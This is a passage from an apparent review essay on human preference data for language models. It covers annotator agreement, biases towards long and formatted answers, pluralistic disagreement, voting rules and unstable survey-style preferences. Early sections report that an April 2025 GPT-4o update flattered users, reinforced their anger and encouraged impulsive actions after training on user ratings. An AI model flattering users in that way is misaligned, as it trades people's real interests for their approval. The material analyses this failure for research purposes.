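The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so participants may have rewarded flattery, disliked criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, and they measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, not how their relationships turned out.

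OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

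The usual tests did not reveal the problem before release. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

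The case is weaker evidence about user ratings than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. But it shows that a developer can collect favourable reactions from users and still release a model that it soon judges unacceptable.

### Average preference is not agreement

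Most of this evidence concerns what people prefer on average. Only two of the studies report how closely annotators agreed on these judgments.

| Source | Agreement between annotators | What the judgments were checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | AC1 of 0.64 to 0.94 for error labels | The researchers' own labels |
| Wen and colleagues | Correlation of 0.63 for programs | Known answers and program tests |
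| Jain and colleagues | None, only individual and majority accuracy | Labels from high-quality raters |
| Chen and colleagues | None for the public label sets | Nothing, only predictability from form |
| LMSYS | None, only votes | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues | None, only average ratings | Willingness to repair the conflict |
| OpenAI | None, only overall user feedback | Expert testers' impressions and later use |

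A real average preference may produce little agreement. If 56% of voters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, two voters will agree only about 51% of the time. If annotators chose the response favored by form 67.4% of the time on every MT-Bench pair, and otherwise chose independently, they would agree on only 56% of pairs. Agreement in preference datasets is usually higher, so the cues that these simple programs detect probably do not explain most of that agreement. They could explain more if annotators followed form closely on some pairs and ignored it on others.

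Even a slight shared preference can decide the result when a developer combines many judgments. If 101 voters each had the same 56% preference for the longer answer, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices can also learn the preference, even though any two annotators' choices would look almost random.

### When liking the style is not a mistake

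People may have good reasons to prefer a longer or warmer answer. A longer answer may include a step the reader needed, and formatting can make instructions easier to follow. A supportive reply may be what someone wants after an argument. If a preference label only records what people like, then annotators who favour these qualities have made no error, and their agreement is evidence of a real preference.

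This defence doesn't help much when annotators are judging facts. Wen's evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Hosking's crowdworkers had to say whether a response contained factual errors, whatever they thought of its style. Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable in ordinary conversation, because people often sound more confident when they know more. But the hidden instructions changed the models' confidence without giving them any more knowledge, so confidence was no longer a good guide to what they knew.

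The defence is much stronger for Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose whichever answer they like. Grok-2-mini's original rank of 6th reflects how well it did with voters, while its adjusted rank of 18th estimates how it would have done if its answers had been about as long and as heavily formatted as its rivals'. Both ranks can be right. A company that wants to know which model its customers will choose should probably use the original ranking, but one that cares mainly about substance has reason to use the adjusted one. LMSYS accepts that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

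Flattery is a harder case. High ratings for sycophantic replies are good evidence that people liked them at the time, and participants' willingness to return suggests that the liking was not just momentary. The ratings are poor evidence that the advice was good for participants. The replies also made them less willing to apologise, although an apology is not always the right outcome. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers relied on a Reddit community's verdict that the person was in the wrong, which is itself a kind of agreement. In the live conversations, nobody independently established who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

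Even a developer who only wants to please users can't assume that more of a popular feature is better. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses only up to the point where repetition became a problem. A reward model that has mostly seen shorter responses could learn to reward length, even past that point. Users also differ in what they like, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality "can't capture every preference".

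## Disagreement that comes from different readings, tastes and values

Annotators who share a bias can agree on the wrong response, and careful, honest annotators can disagree because the request was unclear or because they want different things from an answer. In such cases of disagreement, low agreement is weak evidence that the labels are bad, and what a developer should do about it depends on the cause.

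### Error, ambiguity, taste and values

The table gives one pair for each of four sources of disagreement. The first pair comes from Anthropic's assistant data, part of which Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Zhang and colleagues found the other three in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

| Source of disagreement | Request | The two responses | What could settle it |
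|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | Recommend other ideas for a date, after a mention of board games | An offer to design a board game; a list including dancing, hiking and cooking | A second look |
| Ambiguous request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program) | A description of the server in the first person; an imitation of its command line | Asking the user |
| Taste | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | 356 words on what to consider; 53 words | Knowing who will read it |
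| Values | What are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? | A reply that no such way is acceptable; a list of ways | A decision about what the model should do |

Some real pairs fit more than one row. Yeh and colleagues count the original annotator's choice of the board-game offer as a mistake because that response recommended nothing. They also accept that the user might have meant other board games, so the annotator may have made a mistake about an unclear request.

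Annotators who all understand a request can still disagree because their tastes or values differ. Giving each user their preferred answer can resolve differences in taste, since someone who dislikes long answers loses nothing if other users receive them. But someone who thinks it is wrong to hit animals will object to a model that advises anyone to do it, so a dispute over values would remain.

### Treating disagreement as information

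Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement between annotators often reveals something about the item, although researchers in language technology had long treated it as a sign of poor instructions or poor annotators. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence reported that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, and annotators split between "treats" and "prevents", although the task had not changed.

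Experts could disagree with crowdworkers because they were answering a different question. One sentence mentioned the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked "causes" because they knew that one condition causes the other. Crowdworkers read more literally and marked no relation, which was correct as a reading of the sentence.

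Aroyo and Welty also warned that detailed instructions can raise agreement by forcing annotators into choices they do not believe are right. Annotators in one 2002 project had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a similar story about researchers whose scheme for classifying television violence produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

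Recording a split accurately takes more annotators than most preference datasets use. In the medical experiments, the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 annotators per sentence. With three annotators, an evenly divided population will look unanimous on 25% of items, and one divided nine to one will look split on 27%. A later paper from the same project, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), also criticizes the use of too few annotators, and adds that majority voting imposes a consensus that the data do not contain.

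Aroyo and Welty's evidence does not support their much broader conclusion that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. People can reasonably disagree about what a sentence about typhus expresses, but whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on what people agree on. If truth were consensus, the factual errors that crowdworkers jointly missed in confidently worded answers would not have been errors.

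### Why patterns do more harm than noise

Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) examined how different kinds of disagreement affect a model trained on the labels. Many researchers in their field regarded a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate annotators' mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, the only ones a developer would have, and the correct ones.

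When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low values of kappa, because it had not learned the noise and some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When annotators instead overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The corrupted test labels had the same bias, so the network's measured accuracy could exceed its real accuracy. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the true relationship between the items' features and their labels was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.8 when that relationship was weak.

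Annotators who do not judge on the merits can reverse a weak majority preference. Suppose 55% of attentive annotators prefer the shorter of two responses, and 15% of the pool does not judge on the merits. If those people choose at random, the shorter response receives 0.85 × 55% + 7.5%, or 54% of the votes, and still wins. If they always choose the longer response, the shorter one receives only 47% and loses. Two annotators agree about 50% of the time in either case, so the agreement rate does not show whether the 15% changed the result.

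Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related, which would indicate a pattern. This test cannot work for preferences between two responses, because annotators who disagree always give opposite labels. A developer can still check whether the same annotators keep choosing the longer response, or the one that refuses.

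### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues looked for such patterns in preference data. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, including those that Nvidia had removed from its released data. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

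The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
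| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each column because a pair can have several causes. To test the list, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the percentages are rough.

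Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table is better evidence that preferences matter than that annotators' errors don't. Its "errors" are flaws in the responses, such as an invented fact that one annotator noticed and another missed, and it has no category for inattentive annotators. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, using existing datasets. If one response is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason for a split, but a split caused by a careless click would look the same in the data.

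Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This is consistent with the evidence that longer answers tend to win, because a large minority can still prefer shorter ones. With the 56% preference for longer answers estimated from Chatbot Arena votes, four annotators would split on 86% of otherwise equal pairs.

### Decisive scores for divided opinions

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can be about as confident on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs they agree on, though a developer might hope it would score two divisive responses similarly. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, about the same on diverging pairs, and 66% on pairs where most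 annotators saw a tie.

Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made the model less confident in general, but it still did not separate contested pairs from agreed ones, even though the best-fitting probability for an evenly split pair is 50%. The researchers also measured how often a reward model would rank a randomly chosen contested pair as closer than a randomly chosen agreed one. The ordinary reward models did so between 40% and 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

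Part of the difficulty is that one score per response cannot represent the difference between indifference and division. If everyone finds two responses equally good, their scores should be equal. If half the annotators strongly prefer each, the scores should also be equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each response a range of rewards, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards of the two responses, the difference between them follows a bell curve:

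$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. If the means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split equally between the two responses.

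This model identified contested pairs 61.5% of the time in MultiPref and 58.2% in HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did. This is a real improvement, but the model is still weak at detecting contested pairs.

On MultiPref, an AI judge was about as likely to name a winner when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Its choices followed a policy that nobody had openly adopted. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For unclear requests, it gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked what the user meant. Training a model to ask first would therefore lower its scores, even if many users like being asked.

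### When people would accept both responses

Disagreement can also come from forcing annotators to choose. Suppose 100 annotators all find two responses acceptable but must pick one, and 55 pick the first. Two annotators chosen at random will disagree about half the time, and the majority label will still record the first response as better.

Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's data with two added options, "both are good" and "both are bad". The majority chose "both are bad" for a quarter of the pairs. In one, a user asked for advice on burgling a neighbour's house, and neither response discouraged it. The original annotators had to prefer one of them, and a reward model would learn from that forced choice as if it were a real preference.

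Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied acceptance directly in Malaysia, where people's answers to a simple question can depend on their region and history. One person may say the country became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers drew 107 prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions, including religion, language and work. Each prompt went to three of the 20 participants, along with three responses from different language models, and participants could accept any number of the responses.

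On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. When only the most accepted response for each prompt counted, the first response position won 57 times, against 36 and 14 for the other two. But support for the three positions was much more even than these win counts, with at least two participants accepting the response in each position on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Some of the first position's lead must depend on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted response.

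The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of reaching the threshold, and at least two would have reached it on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore mostly reflects the high acceptance rate, and does not show that participants agreed about which responses deserved acceptance. Under the stricter requirement that all three participants accept at least two responses, the figure was 21.5%, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

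The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they thought about which responses to accept. On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, for example, some accepted a response because it explained the tension between national identity and office practice, while a more practical response won the vote. Chua and colleagues present such cases as illustrations, and say that their small sample cannot represent Malaysia and that they did not match participants to prompts about their own region or community. The models were supposed to take three different positions, but on sensitive topics they sometimes gave similar, cautious answers, which would make it easier for participants to accept several.

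The study also did not ask participants which response they preferred. Someone can find two answers acceptable and still have a good reason to prefer one, and a forced choice would record that preference correctly. The case against forced choice is strongest when a developer takes the label to mean that the losing response was bad.

Scoring AI judges by how often they match the majority label can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Suppose that on 60 of 100 pairs only one response is acceptable and most annotators chose it. On the other 40, both responses are acceptable and most annotators happened to choose the longer one. One judge picks the acceptable response on 50 of the 60 pairs and the longer response on all of the 40, so it matches 90 labels. A second judge picks the acceptable response on 58 of the 60 and the longer response on half of the 40, so it matches 78. The first judge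 scores higher, although it chose an unacceptable response ten times and the second did so only twice.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list approval votes, partial rankings and imprecise ratings among the alternatives to plain comparisons. They want a format that feels natural to people, reveals people's values and gives developers data they can use in training. Forced-choice comparisons are easy to use in training, which may explain their popularity.

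### What filtering removes

Some developers delete the pairs that annotators disagree about. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether this produces a better model. Fifty people compared each pair of short videos in which a simulated figure tried to stand, walk or run. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They could check the results against the simulator's own hand-written measure of success. A score of 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained directly on that measure.

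| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The least agreed pairs produced the worst results on every task, so low agreement was a sign of less useful pairs. But selecting the most agreed pairs did worse than random selection on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within normal variation between runs. One possible reason is that people agree most about easy comparisons, which teach a model little about close ones. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the sets overlapped by 27, which probably made the differences look smaller than they were.

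These results concern simulated walking, where most disagreement presumably arose because the videos were hard to judge. In conversations, filtering can also remove views that no one has judged to be wrong. Suppose 20% of users hold a minority view on some kind of request, and three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair. The minority view wins the majority vote on about 10% of pairs. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the minority view wins just 1.5% of those that remain.

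Removing contested prompts is easier to defend in a test than in training data. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general tests of ability, so that a model does not lose points for a reasonable policy. They examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. In 21 of them the dispute was whether to comply or refuse, and the test's AI judge preferred compliance every time. Removing these prompts would make the test fairer to cautious models, but the developer would still have to decide when a model should refuse.

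### Does pluralism excuse careless labelling?

One objection is that anyone could now defend a sloppy dataset as diverse. Paid annotators do get tired, misread instructions and click at random. Kraus and Kroll want developers to preserve disagreement on subjective questions, but they reject the idea that every answer is equally valid, because some of the variation is always noise.

Yeh and colleagues examined low-agreement pairs, on which three experienced researchers disagreed with each other. They attributed these cases to different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%), subjective requests (28%), two poor responses (4%) or mistakes (2%). The 2% leaves out some crowdworker mistakes. If a crowdworker had made an obvious mistake, the three researchers would probably have agreed that the label was wrong, and the pair would not have been in this group. The researchers'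 majority contradicted the original label on 25% of all the pairs, and some of those labels were surely mistakes.

Better evidence comes from how individual annotators behave across many items. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody was penalized for being given a confusing batch. They then marked annotators as low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other annotator. This test usually filters out people who click at random, without excluding those who dissent for a shared reason.

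For preference labels, the test would count against the only annotator who checks facts, and it would pass a group of annotators who all skim and choose the longer response. Attention checks catch some of the annotators who skim. Kraus and Kroll included a control question in their own study and excluded the 6 of 86 participants who failed it. Collecting the labels again from new annotators also helps, because random clicking will not reproduce a lopsided split, but this won't detect skimming if the new annotators skim too.

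Kraus and Kroll also suggest deciding in advance how much disagreement a question allows. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. If they are asked whether a remark is sexist, they must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Asking for an overall preference combines both kinds of question. A developer who instead asks separately whether a response is accurate and whether the annotator likes it can check the labels when annotators disagree about accuracy and report differences in what they like as a finding.

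### Whose view, and who decides

Disagreement that follows people's backgrounds is unlikely to come from carelessness. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment.

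Given such patterns, a developer can raise agreement by recruiting a narrower group. Two randomly chosen respondents from the whole sample would agree about 47% of the time. If the other 27% of Malay respondents all took the opposite view, two randomly chosen Malay respondents would agree about 61% of the time. Labels from Malay respondents alone would be more consistent, but no better as a measure of what young Malaysians want.

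Recruitment affects which prompts people write as well as how they judge the responses. PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries who held their own conversations with language models. According to Yeh and colleagues, women and non-binary participants raised LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older participants talked more about elections and travel. A narrow pool of annotators might therefore never write the prompts on which other people would disagree.

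Kraus and Kroll used questions from PRISM to choose between two filters for a company's AI assistant. The filters hardly agreed on which questions to block (kappa = 0.09). The researchers recruited 86 people who resembled the assistant's users and asked them whether 50 disputed questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Among the 80 who passed the control question, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. But about 16 people judged each question, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 16 such judgments would have a reliability of roughly 0.81. Most averages leaned towards yes, and the researchers chose the stricter filter. They could get a usable answer despite individual disagreement because they knew whose opinions they needed.

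A difference between groups shows that a view is widespread in one of them, but not that the view is right. If people in one region were more likely to believe that a safe vaccine causes a disease, their preference for responses that repeat this claim would be stable, sincere and typical of the region, but the responses would still be false. On a question of values, there may be no fact to check the preference against, but a developer still has to decide what the model will do.

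Voting does not resolve the disagreement, because the result can depend on how the votes are counted. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. The method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

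The Bradley–Terry model also applies a counting rule, although developers rarely describe it that way. If everyone compares every pair of options, the model ranks them by total wins, which gives the same order as the Borda count. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore rank C first, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C.

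## Answers with no stable preference behind them

Differences of taste and value are lasting, so a person asked again should give the same answer. Other disagreements come from answers that would change if the question were repeated, and agreement figures cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that in one dataset 70% of annotators always choose response A and 30% always choose response B, while in another every annotator chooses A with probability 0.7 each time. Two annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in both datasets. But if everyone labels the same pair of responses again, annotators in the first dataset all repeat their answers, whereas those in the second do so only 58% of the time.

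Retest consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer to the same item on a second occasion. Here it is 100% for the split annotators and 58% for the wavering ones. In the split case, a developer could try to find out which users belong to the 30% and give them responses like B, but there is no such group among the wavering annotators.

### Separating annotators from occasions

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, divides that error by source. For annotator a's label of item i on occasion o, a simple version is

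$$X_{iao} = \mu + \text{item}_i + \text{annotator}_a + (\text{item} \times \text{annotator})_{ia} + e_{iao}$$

The item term is what annotators in general think of the pair. The annotator term is an annotator's general habit, such as choosing whichever response comes first. The interaction is one annotator's lasting view of one pair, such as dislike of a joke that others enjoy. The term e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

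If each annotator labels each item only once, nobody can tell the interaction from e. A second label separates them, because the lasting view affects both labels and e does not. For a two-way choice the calculation is short:

$$\text{share of variance from lasting differences} = \frac{\text{retest consistency} - \text{agreement}}{1 - \text{agreement}}$$

This share is 100% for the split annotators and zero for the wavering ones. With 58% agreement and 80% retest consistency, it is 0.22/0.42, or 52%. Annotators who remember their first answers will repeat them more often, so a retest soon after the first label overstates the share.

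Whether a developer should pay for more annotators or more repeats depends on the same division. If the annotators are wavering, asking one of them ten times reveals as much about the 70% as asking ten of them once, provided the answers are independent, but if they are split, each with a fixed view, the repeats reveal only that one person's view.

### Opinions produced on request

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for the answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews his evidence and the debate that followed. An American election survey asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and their answers two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5. Answers four years apart typically correlated just as strongly, though they should have correlated less if people had been changing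 their minds, because the changes would have accumulated.

Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. On this model, anyone who switched sides between the first two surveys had been guessing, so their answers in the second and third surveys should be unrelated. The model fitted one question, about power and housing, almost perfectly, and others less well. In the extreme case, it implied that up to 80% of people had no real position. Even with 80% answering at random, 60% of people would give the same answer twice to a two-way question, because the 20% with an opinion would repeat it and half of the rest would match by chance. Retest consistency therefore needs a correction for chance, just as agreement between annotators does.

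Several critics blamed the questions instead. Achen concluded in 1975 that most of the error came from the survey, and Erikson rejected a literal reading of Converse's model in 1979. Smith thinks attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, which seems more plausible than two sharply separate groups.

There is other evidence that people answer without much of an opinion. Explicitly offering "don't know" in a survey typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a Gallup poll, 96% of people had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced and 8% wrongly thought it was.

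Comparing two texts is usually easier than judging national energy policy, so non-attitudes are probably less common among preference labels than in opinion surveys. But many annotation tasks have no "don't know" option, so an annotator who cannot read code may have to choose the better of two programs.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

People may also assemble their reasons for an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets had almost exactly the same average payoff.

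About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Seventy-three percent of them put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough. People who choose between bets have no such starting point, and they focus more on the odds.

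Students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which students had one true preference and made random errors in both tasks. To match the results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, where p is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25.

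In a later experiment with real payouts, 14 students made every choice and set every price three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who chose the safer bet all three times. The student priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only the choices or only the prices would have shown a consistent preference, but for opposite bets. Lichtenstein showed the student how a trader could use these answers to take the student's points indefinitely, but the student still could not decide which answer to change.

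In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues from a large body of research that people often construct preferences while answering. One experiment compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. The most important attribute, here the number of lives saved, seems to count for more when people choose directly. Annotators who compare two responses directly might therefore give accuracy more weight than annotators who score each response separately.

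Constructed preferences can fade, and they can sometimes be avoided. Simon (2008) found that the changes in people's preferences while they reached a decision had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals between bets in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few annotators work under such conditions. Reversals persist outside such markets. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) again found that people's attitudes to risk reversed with the method of asking. In valuation experiments, an arbitrary number can also shift what people say they would pay.

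### One criterion, several meanings

Even annotators with firm preferences may interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Psychologists say a measure lacks invariance when it works differently for different groups in this way.

Suppose 70% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while 30% take it to mean supportive and choose B. Their labels would be identical to those of the split annotators above. But all of them might agree that A is more informative and B more supportive, so asking about each quality separately would produce no disagreement. A developer who mistook the split for a difference in taste might build a personalised model when the instructions needed rewriting.

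| What lies behind the answers | Same question again | Question reworded or in a new format |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answers often change | Answers often change |
| A preference built during questioning | Answers may repeat | Answers may change |
| A personal reading of "helpful" | Answers repeat | Answers repeat if the reading stays the same |
| A stable taste or value | Answers repeat | Answers repeat |

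A retest can detect non-attitudes, but it may miss constructed preferences if the wording stays the same, because the same question prompts the same reasoning. It also cannot distinguish an annotator's personal interpretation of the criterion from a stable taste. To do that, researchers have to find out how annotators understood the question.

### Conflicting scores from the same person

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets, PRISM, whose participants scored the responses they received, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had judged, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

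Some annotators gave very different scores to identical or equivalent items. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0, although the researchers considered the requests equivalent.

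The overall percentages are much weaker evidence than these cases. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator scored two different responses to the same prompt, which could reasonably deserve different scores. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. The paper mentions a wider pool of pairs but does not explain why the rate is nearly three times as high.

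The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because it counts some expected differences in ratings as inconsistency. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of those pairs deserved different ratings. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are cases in which an annotator rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected. Only 31 have ratings that differ by more than 15 points in the opposite direction.

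The 15-point threshold is also easy to exceed. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in annotators' scores. On a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from zero, so this rule will flag many pairs whether annotators are steady or erratic. On wider sets of pairs, a threshold of one standard deviation of each annotator's own score differences flagged 46% of pairs in PRISM and 31% in PluriHarms. Doubling that threshold reduced the rates to 21% and 15%.

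Scores can also change without the preference changing. Someone who scores every response 20 points lower on a bad day still puts the same response first. To retest preference labels, researchers would have to check whether people choose the same response twice, which neither analysis did.

### Why the scores changed

To find out why scores changed, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM with identical prompts, responses and models. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They classed the geocaching scores as a non-attitude. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference because the annotator could have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive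 on the other.

These explanations depend heavily on the researchers' own scheme. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about such content. They cite the link between content and classification as evidence for the scheme, but the scheme partly produced that link. A slip of the mouse could also explain some of the extreme scores, and earlier turns in a conversation could give the same reply a different meaning. The 44 cases cannot be used to calculate a retest rate, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores and left out exact repeats that received similar ones.

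The test of wording is more informative, although it rests on just three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

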